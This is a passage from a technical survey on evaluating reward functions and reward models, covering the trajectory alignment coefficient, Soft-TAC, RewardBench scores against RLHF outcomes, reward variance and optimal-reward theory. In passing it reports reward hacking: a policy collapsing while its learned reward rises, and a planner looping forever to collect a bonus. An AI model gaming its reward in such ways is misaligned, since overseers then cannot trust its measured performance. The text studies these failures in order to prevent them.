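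Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 people who work with reinforcement learning. The task, Hungry-Thirsty, takes place on a four-by-four grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent should spend as much time as possible without hunger, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. Participants saw a domain expert's ranking of 12 trajectories, then repeatedly chose between two reward functions. Each participant worked under three conditions:

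| Information about each reward | Better reward chosen | Workload (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| The reward function only | 65% | 3.19 |
| Reward function and score | 93% | 1.96 |
| Reward function, score and a plot of both rankings | 95% | 1.83 |

The "better" reward in each pair was the one that produced better policies on average across several learning algorithms and settings. Participants were also faster with the score, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the measured times did not include ranking the trajectories.

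This is good evidence that people find it hard to judge a reward by reading it, but weaker evidence that human rankings can identify a good reward. The "expert" ranking came from the task's own performance measure, which the researchers also used to judge the policies. The rewards in most pairs also differed widely in quality. In 11 of the 12 pairs, agents trained on the worse reward went without hunger for fewer than two steps out of 200, compared with 30 to 52 steps for agents trained on the better one.

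In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) set a harder task. Eleven practitioners tuned the eight weights of a reward for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that should land between two flags. One of the researchers had compared 148 pairs of video clips, and participants saw 15 of these pairs. All eleven participants could see both clips' returns for every pair as they changed the weights, but only six also saw the score.

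Policies trained on those six people's rewards landed on the pad in 63% of attempts, compared with 20% for the five people without the score (p = 0.042). The second group's mean and standard error are both 0.20, which, apart from rounding, is possible only if one person's reward succeeded every time and the other four never did. One more successful reward in that group would have changed the result considerably. The control group could have counted the agreements themselves, so the benefit may come mainly from having a single number to improve.

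### Learning a reward from the score

Even with the score, participants adjusted their weights an average of 44 times. The 2026 paper therefore also trains reward models to maximise the score directly. The coefficient itself is unsuitable for this, because it jumps when a pair changes order and is flat everywhere else. *Soft-TAC* replaces it with the average over all pairs of

tanh(α × (return of the preferred trajectory − return of the other)).

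The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, and a larger α makes the rise steeper. As α grows, the average approaches the original coefficient.

Preference learning usually minimises a cross-entropy loss, which keeps growing as the model gets a pair more badly wrong, so a few mistaken labels can have a large influence. Soft-TAC levels off, so a pair that the model gets very wrong has almost no effect on training. Muslimani and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data and very large α, random labelling errors don't change which reward is optimal, as long as each label is more likely to be right than wrong and some available reward fits all the correct labels.

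| Task and measure | Soft-TAC | Cross-entropy | Task's own reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander, landings on the pad | 70% | 50% | 100% |
| Reacher, return | −23.3 | −30.6 | −3.5 |
| Hopper, return | 1,011 | 991 | 2,540 |
| Gran Turismo 7, lap time | 270.7 s | 277.7 s | 276.0 s |

The difference was statistically significant only in Gran Turismo 7, a realistic racing game, and there the preferences came from lap times instead of people. Training with cross-entropy gave progress along the track a weight of 0.5, because errors on some pairs cancelled the signal from the rest, while Soft-TAC gave it a weight of 7. In a second racing experiment, Soft-TAC learned one reward from preferences for aggressive driving and another from preferences for timid driving. Agents trained on the aggressive reward overtook and collided far more often than those trained on the timid one.

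In the other three tasks, both methods fell well short of the task's own reward. Fitting human comparisons doesn't guarantee that a reward will train a good policy, whichever loss one uses.

### What happens when designers rely on trial and error

Most designers use none of these checks. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 experts, and 92% said they had designed their latest reward function by trial and error, training an agent, looking at the result and adjusting the reward.

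This can overfit a reward to one learner. Booth and colleagues, by analogy with ordinary machine learning, call a reward overfitted if it beats some alternative with the learning algorithm and settings that the designer tried, but loses to it across a wider range of algorithms and settings. They tested this in Hungry-Thirsty, where a reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. They ranked 5,196 such functions by the performance of agents trained on them. When they changed the discount factor, the learning rate or the algorithm, the new ranking was largely uncorrelated with the old one.

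They also asked 30 experts to train the best agent they could in this task. The experts chose the reward function, the algorithm and its settings, and 68% of them overfitted the reward to their other choices. More seriously, 53% wrote a reward whose optimal policy differed significantly from the behaviour they intended.

Booth and colleagues trace many of these errors to experts grading each state separately, even though the agent maximises the sum of rewards. Suppose a designer gives 1 for not being hungry, 0.9 for being hungry but not thirsty, and 0 for being both. This order is sensible, but an agent that stands at the water and drinks for all 200 steps earns roughly 160, while the policy that eats as often as possible earns at most about 145, because it is free of hunger for only about 96 steps. Comparing two whole trajectories would have exposed this error before any training.

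Computing the coefficient involves no training on the candidate reward, so using it can't overfit the reward to a learning algorithm in this way. For the same reason, it can't be used to predict whether an agent will learn from the reward. Knox and colleagues accept trial and error for finding that out, if the designer keeps the shaping terms separate from the true reward. They also accept changing the true reward when watching an agent has changed the designer's mind about what the task requires.

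### Reading a simplified reward

A designer can also inspect the reward function itself, but shaping can make the reward for a simple goal unreadable. Jenner and Gleave search over potentials for the equivalent reward that is easiest to read, then plot it. They try two definitions of "easy to read", one favouring rewards that are near zero on most transitions and the other favouring rewards that change little from one step to the next.

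For example, R2 in the two-state task gives 4 for moving from A to B, −4 for moving back and 0 for staying. Shaping R2 with a potential of 2.67 at A and −2.67 at B turns it into a reward of −1.33 for staying in A, 1.33 for staying in B and 0 for moving. This version has the smallest total size of any shaped copy of R2, and it makes it obvious that the agent should be in B.

On a ten-by-ten grid, the method recovered something close to the original reward from copies with several kinds of shaping, including random potentials. Rewards learned from preferences or demonstrations remained noisy and hard to read. Since no potential could remove this noise, Jenner and Gleave conclude that much of it is real error in the learned rewards. A plot that stays noisy therefore suggests that the reward contains errors, but it doesn't show how much harm they would do. The mountain car task has infinitely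 many transitions, so Jenner and Gleave could plot rewards only along expert trajectories, which would miss errors elsewhere.

### Behaviour that nobody ranked

Human comparisons, like any other coverage distribution, test a reward only on the behaviour they include. With a penalty of 0.5 for ignored notifications, the app's reward ranks all five pairs as the user does. But it also gives a return of 10 to a day of ten false alarms that the user clicks on in a panic, five times the return of the best day in the table. The user never saw such a day, so the perfect score doesn't measure how well the reward handles it.

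Muslimani and colleagues recommend showing people different kinds of trajectories, and generated theirs by stopping agents' training at different stages. Such agents make beginners' mistakes but may miss exploits that a fully trained agent would find. A designer can also train a policy on each of the few candidates that pass the less demanding checks, then ask people to compare its behaviour with the other trajectories, as in the repair method of the previous section.

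### Mistaken and inconsistent judgements

Random mistakes in the human judgements lower every score. If a person gets one pair in ten wrong, a perfect reward has an expected score of 0.8. With 15 independent pairs, that score has a standard deviation of about 0.15, so a difference between 0.8 and 0.7 is only weak evidence that one reward is better than another.

More comparisons reduce this kind of noise, but they don't help when the evidence misleads people. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two raters watched videos of trained robots. Their ratings of task completion had a correlation of 0.83, but their ratings of how natural the robot looked had a correlation of only 0.54. Completion ratings correlated well with the benchmark's scores for simple manipulation tasks (0.78) but poorly for robots that assist patients (0.36). One of those robots scored well for scratching a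 patient's arm even though it pressed at one point with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. Force is hard to see on video, so raters need to see the measurements as well.

People may also judge something other than total reward. *Models of Human Preference for Learning Reward Functions* argues that when people compare short clips, they consider how far the behaviour departs from the best possible decisions, as well as the sum of rewards in the clip. A person might prefer a clip of a car making good progress from a bad position to one of a car wasting a good position, even if the second clip contains more reward. The coefficient would count this preference as an error in the reward. Comparing complete trajectories from the same starting state largely avoids the problem, because the best achievable return is then the same for both, so the trajectory with the higher return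 also comes closer to it.

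## How are the reward models of language models compared?

The reward model used to train a chatbot takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. Developers fit it to people's choices between answers, usually with the Bradley-Terry model, which puts the probability that a person prefers the first of two answers at 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the first answer's score minus the second's. If the first answer scores 1 point higher, the model predicts that people will prefer it 73% of the time. In the terms of the earlier sections, the prompt is the state, the whole answer is the action, and the task ends after that single step.

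Developers use the scores either to train the language model with RLHF, usually with a KL penalty, or for *best-of-N sampling*, which doesn't change the language model. The model writes N answers to a prompt, and the user sees only the one with the highest score.

### Which changes to the scores matter?

Suppose a reward model gives every answer to an easy question 5 extra points. The score differences between answers to the same question don't change, so best-of-N picks the same answer. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) proves that two reward models that differ only by an amount depending on the prompt predict the same human preferences and have the same optimal policy under a KL penalty. Adding such an amount is potential shaping in a one-step task. In the example, the potential is −5 for the prompt and 0 for the end of the task. The extra points matter when someone compares scores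 across prompts, for example by keeping only training examples that score above a threshold.

Multiplying all scores by a positive number was harmless in the earlier sections, but it isn't when the KL penalty has a fixed strength β. Doubling the scores has the same effect as halving β. In the notification app with β = 0.1, doubling the scores would raise the share of false alarms from 1.7% to 12%.

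A nonlinear rescaling can also change which of two policies has the higher average score. For example, squaring the scores of three answers might change them from 0, 0.6 and 1 to 0, 0.36 and 1. Best-of-N still picks the same answer. But the average for a policy that always gives the middle answer falls from 0.6 to 0.36, which is below the 0.5 average of a policy that gives the best and worst answers equally often. If the reference policy gives all three answers equally often and β is 0.5, the optimal policy's share of middle answers falls from 28% to 20%.

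| Change to the scores | Best-of-N | Training with a fixed KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Adding an amount that depends only on the prompt | Same choice | Same optimal policy |
| Multiplying by a positive number | Same choice | Same as changing the penalty's strength |
| Nonlinear increasing function | Same choice | Different optimal policy |

*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) uses such a rescaling to reduce reward hacking. According to *InfAlign* (2024), the best rescaling depends on the starting policy and on what happens to the answers after training, such as whether users will see the best of several.

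### Accuracy benchmarks

The usual way to compare reward models is to count how often they score the right answer above a wrong one. *RewardBench* (2024) was the first benchmark for this. Each item has a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer, and a reward model gets the item right if it scores the chosen answer higher. Random guessing would get half the items right. Ai2's launch announcement, *RewardBench*, lists four categories: chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning.

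The benchmark is now mainly of historical interest. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) describes scores on it as close to saturation. Some training data also overlapped with the test. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports that the developers of one leading reward model removed 4,957 training pairs that overlapped with the benchmark's prompts. It also reports that reward models with higher scores on such benchmarks are not always less socially biased.

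*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made the test harder. Each prompt outside the Ties subset comes with one right answer and three wrong ones, so a random guess is right 25% of the time. About 70% of the prompts are unpublished questions that people had asked chatbots. The table shows how the wrong answers differ from the right ones. It also gives the scores of the best reward model in the paper, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, and of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general language model used as a judge.

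| Subset | Prompts | What is wrong with the wrong answers | Skywork | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Factual errors, confirmed by two language models | 84.6 | 75.5 |
| Precise instructions | 160 | They break a rule such as "answer without the letter u" | 66.3 | 61.9 |
| Math | 183 | Incorrect results, checked by hand | 77.6 | 89.8 |
| Safety | 450 | They comply where the model should refuse | 96.7 | 88.1 |
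| Focus | 495 | They are off-topic or unresponsive | 98.4 | 80.5 |
| Ties | 102 | Incorrect, while several other answers are equally good | 81.2 | 81.1 |
| Average | | | 84.1 | 79.5 |

The Ties subset has questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model does well if it scores every right answer above every wrong one and the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gaps among the right ones.

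*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports higher scores on RewardBench 2, 93.4% for GPT-5 and 92.0% for Gemini 3 Pro, but it splits each item into three separate pairs and leaves out the Ties subset. If a judge wins 93.4% of pairs and its mistakes are independent, it beats all three wrong answers only 81% of the time. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reward Modeling* database has RewardBench 2 results for 188 models and lists the benchmark as not saturated.

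Most of the newer benchmarks cover particular kinds of output. *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models on mixed text and images, *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) on long answers, and *LegalRewardBench* (2026) on law. *LegalRewardBench* tests both reward models that output a number and *generative* ones, which are language models that write out a judgement. Generative models can favour whichever answer comes first, so the benchmark presents each pair in both orders and averages the results. In *OSReward* (2026), 27 vision-language models judge whether an agent operating a computer completed its task, by default from the last five states of the attempt.

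*Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) compares agentic judges, which use tools or work in several steps, with ordinary reasoning reward models on three benchmarks. It finds that the agentic judges aren't consistently better. On JudgeBench, a test of factual and logical correctness, strong ordinary models match or slightly beat the best agentic judges.

### Does accuracy predict the quality of the result?

Reward models that score higher on benchmarks tend to pick better answers in best-of-N sampling, where a reward model chooses among N answers to the same prompt. Malik and colleagues had one language model write 16 answers to each prompt in seven sets of tasks, and had each of 113 reward models pick one answer per prompt. The reward models' scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the answers they picked. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) also found a positive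 relationship, using the first RewardBench and 32 answers per prompt, although reward models with similar accuracy sometimes gave quite different results.

The relationship is much weaker for training. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models, those with higher scores on the first RewardBench tended to give worse results after RLHF. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four language models with each of 13 reward models. They used a reward model as the true reward, in place of human judgement.

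| Study | Reward models | Use | Relationship between accuracy and quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | 113 | Best of 16 | Correlation of 0.87 |
| Malik and colleagues | 17 | Training | Weak reward models do worse; the rest are hard to rank |
| Shang and colleagues | 13 | Training | Correlations below 0.4, some negative |
| Lai and colleagues | 7 | Training | Correlations of 0.22 to 0.38 |

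In training experiments by Malik and colleagues, reward models with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies, as long as they suited the language model being trained. Results were clearly worse when the reward model had a different starting model from the policy or had learned from a different kind of prompt, even when it scored at the top of the benchmark. As with EPIC on robot tasks, benchmark scores can't be used to rank several decent rewards.

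Shang and colleagues measured accuracy on the same prompts they used for training and still got low correlations, so a mismatch between test and training prompts can't fully explain them.

Lai and colleagues suggest that some generative reward models choose the right answer for the wrong reason. For example, a judge comparing two replies to someone whose presentation went badly might correctly prefer the kinder one, but do so because it has bullet points. Training on that judge's verdicts would teach the policy to write bullet points. In their main example, the reward models RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B had almost the same accuracy on pairs from RewardBench 2 (88.5% and 87.9%). The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed even though its reward rose steadily. RRM-32B's reasons didn't match a reference explanation in 36.7% of its correct verdicts,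 compared with 20.1% for Qwen3-14B.

Counting a verdict as correct only if its reason is also right raised the correlation between accuracy and policy quality to between 0.92 and 0.96 on three benchmarks. However, much of the difference from ordinary accuracy is due to one reward model, RRM-32B. The paper's figures for the other six give correlations of 0.65 to 0.81 for ordinary accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for the stricter measure. Checking the reasons probably helps, but seven reward models are too few to show by how much.

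Which reward model is better can also depend on when policy training stops. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compares a judge trained for the job with an off-the-shelf one of the same size. With the trained judge, the policy's rating on a separate reference scale peaked at 803 and then fell to 501, below the 542 that the policy trained with the off-the-shelf judge had at the same step. In another experiment in the paper, the most accurate version of a judge wasn't the best one to train with.

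### Why picking answers is easier to predict than training

Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, which is also all that accuracy measures. A benchmark in which the reward model must pick the best of four answers is almost a small version of best-of-N. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N.

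Best-of-N also limits how far the output can move from the language model's usual answers. Picking the best of 16 answers can make any particular answer at most 16 times as likely. The coverage coefficient C from the section on learned rewards is therefore at most √16 = 4, so the reward model's average error on the chosen answers is at most four times its root mean squared error on the language model's own answers. Training has no built-in limit and can make a rare, overvalued answer thousands of times as likely.

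In training, the effect of an error also depends on how likely the learner is to give the answer and how the answer's score compares with the learner's average. *Policy gradient* methods, the usual way to train language models on a reward, make an answer more likely if it scores above that average and generally less likely if it scores below. Suppose the learner's average score for a prompt is 0.6, and a reward model gives the right answer 0.3 and a wrong one 0.4. This ranking is wrong, but training pushes the learner away from both answers, so the mistake may do little harm. Shang and colleagues also prove that errors on answers the learner almost never gives have little effect over a limited period of training.

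Some errors in the reward even help training. In one simulation, the best answer has a reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8 and all the others have −1. If the policy starts out much more likely to give the mediocre answer than the best one, training on the true reward makes it concentrate on the mediocre answer and stall there for a long time. If the mediocre answer is wrongly given −1, the policy moves directly to the best one.

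Shang and colleagues therefore propose a *harm-aware accuracy*, which ignores a wrong ranking if all the wrong answers score below the learner's average. It usually predicted training results better than ordinary accuracy, but its correlations with them were also below 0.4, so the harmless errors it removes seem to account for only part of the gap.

### An accurate reward model can be slow to learn from

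Razin and colleagues point out that accuracy also doesn't measure *reward variance*, the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to the learner's own answers to a prompt. If this variance is close to zero, the learner gets almost the same score whatever it answers, so the scores give it little indication of what to change.

Suppose a learner gives a poor answer half the time, a fair one 30% of the time and a good one 20% of the time. It practically never writes nonsense. Two reward models score these answers on the same scale from 0 to 1:

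| Answer | Learner's probability | True reward | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense | about 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Poor | 50% | 0.2 | 0.98 | 0.2 |
| Fair | 30% | 0.6 | 0.99 | 0.1 |
| Good | 20% | 1 | 1 | 1 |

P ranks all six pairs correctly. Q ranks the poor answer above the fair one, so its accuracy is 83%. But almost all of P's range lies between nonsense and the other answers, and its rewards for the learner's answers have a variance of only 0.00006, compared with 0.11 for Q. If training adjusts a separate number for each answer in proportion to the gradient, the true reward initially rises 26 times as fast with Q as with P.

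Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the inverse cube root of the variance. Reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this minimum time 10 times as long. The result holds for both the true reward and the learned one, however accurate the reward model is.

The test used a language model with 2.8 billion parameters and six reward models. Five of the reward models learned from different mixtures of the learner's own answers and answers from other models. The sixth was the true reward (again simulated by another reward model) with its scores moved closer together but kept in the same order. The table shows three of the five mixtures.

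| Reward | Variance | Accuracy, learner's answers | Accuracy, other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned only from the learner's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Learned from an equal mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Learned only from other answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the squeezed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models did. Early in training, one learned reward worked better than the true reward. Across the six reward models, the rise in true reward after one pass through the data had a correlation of 0.83 with variance, but −0.28 with accuracy on the learner's answers and −0.51 with accuracy on other answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

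The negative correlations come partly from including a perfectly accurate reward that the researchers deliberately made hard to learn from, and Razin and colleagues say that such correlations won't appear in every set of reward models. High variance alone also doesn't guarantee the largest gain in true reward. Of four public reward models in a second experiment, the one with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own score but not in the true reward, because it was inaccurate. An inaccurate reward model that raises the true reward faster at first also loses this advantage with longer training, because the true reward levels off sooner and may start to fall.

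Stretching P's scores would solve the problem in the example above, where P's small differences are exact. Some training algorithms, such as GRPO, stretch scores automatically by dividing the scores for each prompt by their standard deviation. But in a real reward model, differences of 0.01 may be mostly noise, and stretching enlarges the noise too.

### Comparing reward models with each other

Benchmarks compare each reward model with a set of correct answers. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) instead compares ten leading reward models with each other. Each model scored every token in its vocabulary, about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens depending on the model, as a one-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

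Every two models' rankings of the tokens were positively correlated, as measured by Kendall's tau, but the strength of the correlation varied widely. For example, two reward models from the same developer scored tokens very differently. The one built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "love" and "wonder", and its lowest to slurs and words about violence. The one built on Meta's Llama gave its highest scores to "freedom" and "opportunity", and many of its lowest-scoring tokens were fragments of program code. Both also gave very low scores to some words for minority groups, probably because those words appear often in the rejected answers of the training data.

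Models with similar positions on the RewardBench leaderboard tended to rank the tokens similarly. Leaderboard position and base model (the language model a reward model starts from) together explained 80% of the variation in agreement between models. This makes it risky to replace one reward model with another that has a similar benchmark score but a different base.

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examines how the base model affects a reward model. Across 54 versions of a question asking for the best thing, reward models built on Llama favoured words about achievement, while those built on Gemma favoured words about relationships. The same difference appeared in the original language models, before any training on preferences. It also persisted when the researchers trained new reward models on both bases with identical data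 and settings.

To compare the language models themselves, they turned a pair of them into a reward function. The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty also works backwards: any policy is optimal for the reward

β × log(new probability / reference probability) + any amount that depends only on the prompt.

With Gemma as the reference and Llama as the new policy, the log ratio of their token probabilities gives the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama. Very rare tokens can have extreme log ratios, so the researchers weighted each ratio by the token's average probability under the two models. In all 21 pairings of Gemma and Llama models, "freedom" scored higher than "love".

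One-word answers make an exhaustive comparison possible, but they are a strange coverage distribution because most of the vocabulary consists of word fragments, code and symbols that no chatbot would give as an answer. These tokens dominate a correlation over the whole vocabulary, even though disagreement about the top few words matters more for training. Kendall's tau also ignores the size of the differences between scores, so it suits best-of-N sampling better than training.

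Distances like EPIC do account for the size of the differences. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) lists EPIC, DARD and STARC as ways to evaluate reward models for RLHF. However, the closest applications are to models that score images. For example, *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) computes the EPIC distance for rewards from CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a description.

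For single answers to prompts, the equivalent of canonicalisation is to subtract each prompt's average score from the scores of its answers. Suppose one reward model gives two answers scores of 0 and 1 on each of two prompts, and another gives 0 and 1 on the first prompt but 10 and 11 on the second. The Pearson distance between the raw scores is 0.67, close to the value for unrelated rewards. After subtracting each prompt's average, the distance is 0, which is correct because both models score the same answer higher by the same amount on each prompt.

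Such a distance would still be zero between model P and the true reward in the example above if the comparison covered only the learner's three usual answers, because P's scores for them are a scaled-down copy of the true scores. Shang and colleagues object more generally that distances of this kind don't account for how policy gradient learns.

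## Which reward function is best for a particular learning agent?

The distances in the earlier sections depend on the reward functions and sometimes on the environment, but not on the agent that learns from the rewards. But one agent may succeed with a reward function where another fails, because it plans further ahead or has more time to learn. An older line of research looks for the reward function that best suits a given agent.

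### Fitness and reward

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, borrowed the idea from evolution. An animal's evolutionary success depends on its offspring, but animals also enjoy exploring and playing, which contribute to that success only indirectly. In the same way, an agent's reward can differ from its fitness, the designer's measure of its success. The optimal reward function is the one whose agent achieves the highest expected fitness:

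R* = argmax E[F(h)], over all R in 𝓡

Here 𝓡 is the set of reward functions under consideration, and h is the history of the agent learning from R in an environment drawn at random from some set. F(h) is the fitness of that history. Because the average covers many environments, the optimal reward reflects what they have in common, and the agent has to learn what is specific to each one.

If 𝓡 includes the fitness gained at each step as one possible reward, the optimal reward can't do worse than that one. Singh and colleagues showed that it can do better, using the original version of the Hungry-Thirsty task, in which a thirsty agent can't eat. The agent spends 75,000 steps on a six-by-six grid of four rooms, with food and water in random corners. Eating removes the agent's hunger for one step, and each step without hunger adds 1 to its fitness. After a drink, thirst returns with probability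 0.1 at each step.

Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, giving each the learning rate and amount of exploration that suited it best. The best one was:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Drinking adds nothing to fitness, but this reward penalises thirst by 0.04 while the agent is hungry. Every reward that beat the best purely fitness-based one had such a penalty. The size of the penalty mattered too, because some rewards kept the agent free of thirst much more of the time but produced less fitness.

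A reward function that was positive when the agent was not hungry and 0 otherwise did very badly. Singh and colleagues suggest that it failed because it had no negative values. Their agent started with value estimates close to zero, so a small penalty at each step would have encouraged exploration by making the actions it had tried look worse than the ones it had not.

*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, describes a second experiment. The agent had to open a closed box and eat the food inside on the next step, before it escaped. In one condition, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 of the agent's 20,000 steps. The best of 54,000 reward functions gave a hungry agent −0.01 while a box was half open and −0.05 otherwise. The agent therefore practised opening boxes while they were still empty, and could eat as soon as food appeared. It also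 learned to run back and forth between the two boxes, while an agent with the best fitness-based reward mostly waited beside one of them.

### Why a limited agent may need a different reward

Sorg (2011) explains in *The Optimal Reward Problem* that giving an agent a reward other than the designer's own objective can help only if the agent has some limitation, such as a short planning horizon, a poor memory or too little time to learn. An agent with unlimited computation that makes the best possible use of everything it knows already achieves the highest possible expected fitness when its reward is the designer's objective.

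Changing the reward function can help an agent that is bad at maximising the original one, as a small example shows, although the agent might be just as bad at maximising the new one.

A hungry agent stands at a fork. One step to the left is a snack worth 1. To the right is a corridor of two cells, with a meal worth 10 at the end, three steps from the fork. The agent can turn back in the corridor, and eating either the snack or the meal ends the task. The discount factor is 0.9, and fitness is the value of the food eaten. The agent looks a fixed number of steps ahead, takes the first step of the best plan it finds, and then plans again. It can have one of three rewards:

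- **Food only** is the value of the food.
- **Bonus** adds 2 for each step from the fork into the corridor.
- **Shaped** is the food-only reward with potential shaping. The potentials are the best possible returns from each cell, which are 8.1 at the fork, then 9 and 10 in the corridor.

The table shows the agent's fitness.

| Reward | Looks 2 steps ahead | Looks 3 steps ahead | Looks 4 or more steps ahead |
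|---|---|---|---|
| Food only | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Bonus | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Shaped | 10 | 10 | 10 |

With the food-only reward, an agent that looks two steps ahead finds the snack on one side and nothing on the other, so it takes the snack. With the bonus, it enters the corridor instead and gets close enough to find the meal.

With the same bonus, an agent that looks four steps ahead never eats. From the first corridor cell, going straight to the meal has a return of 9. Going back to the fork, collecting the bonus again and then eating has a return of 0.9 × 2 + 0.729 × 10 = 9.09, so the agent turns back every time it reaches this cell.

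The shaped reward is 0 for every step towards the meal and negative for everything else, including −7.1 for the snack. Even an agent that looks only one step ahead would reach the meal. But the designer has to solve the task before calculating the potentials.

### Sorg's experiments

Sorg tested limited planning with an agent that searched for worms at the ends of three corridors. To plan a route to a worm from anywhere, the agent had to look eight steps ahead. Sorg added a bonus for actions the agent had not taken recently and searched for the best weights. The new reward helped agents that looked one to seven steps ahead, in some cases as much as two more steps of planning would have. It made no difference to agents that looked eight steps ahead, or to agents that didn't plan and moved at random.

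Other agents planned far enough ahead but had poor information about their surroundings. One could see a worm only when standing on it, and didn't remember where it had already looked. Another could not tell two cells in a dark room apart. A third did not account for the direction of a strong wind depending on where the worm was. The table shows the average number of worms eaten per step. In the last column, the first figure is for an agent that remembers where it has looked, and the other two are for agents that take the best route around the confusing area.

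| Limitation | Random actions | Designer's objective | Best reward found | Reference agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-range sight | 0.0060 | 0.00001 | 0.0745 | 0.1153 |
| Dark room | 0.0044 | 0.0138 | 0.0895 | 0.0903 |
| Wind | 0.0018 | 0.0335 | 0.0806 | 0.0826 |

The first agent did worse than random with the designer's objective because it kept checking the same place. The best reward for this agent gave it a large bonus for actions it had not taken recently. In the other two cases, the best reward penalised visits to places where the agent's predictions were often wrong. The reward found for the dark room also worked well in the wind (0.0782), which suggests that a reward designed around an agent's weakness can work in other environments.

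The best reward can even reverse the designer's preferences. In another of Sorg's tasks, a fish was worth 1 and a worm 0.04, but to catch a fish the agent had to carry a worm across the grid without eating it. Learning to fish took about 12,000 steps. For agents that lived between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, the best reward strongly favoured worms and penalised fish, because too little time remained for fishing to be worthwhile. From 26,000 steps on, the best reward penalised worms, so that the agent would not eat its bait. Agents whose reward kept the designer's ordering didn't benefit from fishing until they lived for 40,000 steps.

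### Two different questions

The optimal-reward framework evaluates a reward function by the behaviour it produces in a particular agent. Its measure is expected fitness, which is how well that agent is expected to do with the reward in the time it has. The framework is the theory behind the rollout method, which makes it the main alternative to direct comparison. Direct comparison instead measures how similarly two reward functions rank behaviours.

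In the food example, the food-only and shaped rewards have an EPIC distance of 0, but an agent that looks two steps ahead achieves a fitness of 1 with the food-only reward and 10 with the shaped one. The bonus reward is a positive distance from both, because it ranks going back and forth forever above eating the meal. A designer who tested the bonus reward only on agents that look two or three steps ahead would see perfect results, and would discover this flaw only after improving the planner. An optimal reward is optimal only for the agent and environments used to find it, and Booth and colleagues measured this kind of overfitting in the same Hungry-Thirsty task.

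### The action gap and the subjective discount

Some researchers have looked for properties of a reward function that predict how fast an agent will learn from it, so that designers can compare rewards without training an agent on each one. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (Sowerby, Zhou and Littman, 2022) studies two such properties. To use either, the designer must know the target policy, the behaviour the agent should learn.

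The *action gap* in a state is the difference in value between the best action and the second best. When the gap is large, small errors in the agent's estimates are less likely to make it choose the wrong action.

The *subjective discount* is the smallest discount factor for which the target policy is optimal at that value and at every value up to the environment's own discount factor. When it is low, the agent can find the right behaviour without looking far ahead. In the food example, the meal is better than the snack under the food-only reward when 10γ² is more than 1, so the subjective discount is about 0.32. It is 0 for the shaped reward. The bonus reward has no subjective discount, because it doesn't make the target policy optimal at the environment's discount factor of 0.9.

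The smallest action gap is 1.71 for both the food-only and shaped rewards, because shaping changes the value of every action in a state by the same amount. Rewards that differ only by shaping therefore have the same action gap, but they can have different subjective discounts.

Sowerby and colleagues generated about 10 million random reward functions for a small grid with a goal and a pool of lava. The target policy was optimal under only 5,000 of them, or 0.05%. They trained an agent on each of these with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of every action in every state. Learning speeds varied widely, and rewards with a low subjective discount reliably led to fast learning.

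A linear program can find the reward with the largest action gap for a chosen subjective discount. For the grid, it gave a reward of −0.0223 per step, 0.6119 at the goal and −1 in the lava. In 100,000 steps, the agent's preferred action matched the target policy 88,364 times with this reward, compared with 83,666 times with the textbook values of −0.04, 1 and −1. Agents learned fastest from rewards with an intermediate subjective discount, rather than the lowest one.

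A second test used a chain of 60 states with the goal at one end and the agent at the other. Sowerby and colleagues required an action gap of at least 0.01 when calculating the subjective discount.

| Reward | Subjective discount |
|---|---|
| 1 at the goal | None, because the gap is too small |
| −1 per step | 0.925 |
| −1 per step, 1 at the goal | 0.924 |
| The same, but −0.7 at every third state | 0.951 |
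| The same, but rising values at every third state | 0.823 |
| A separate value for every state | 0.213 |

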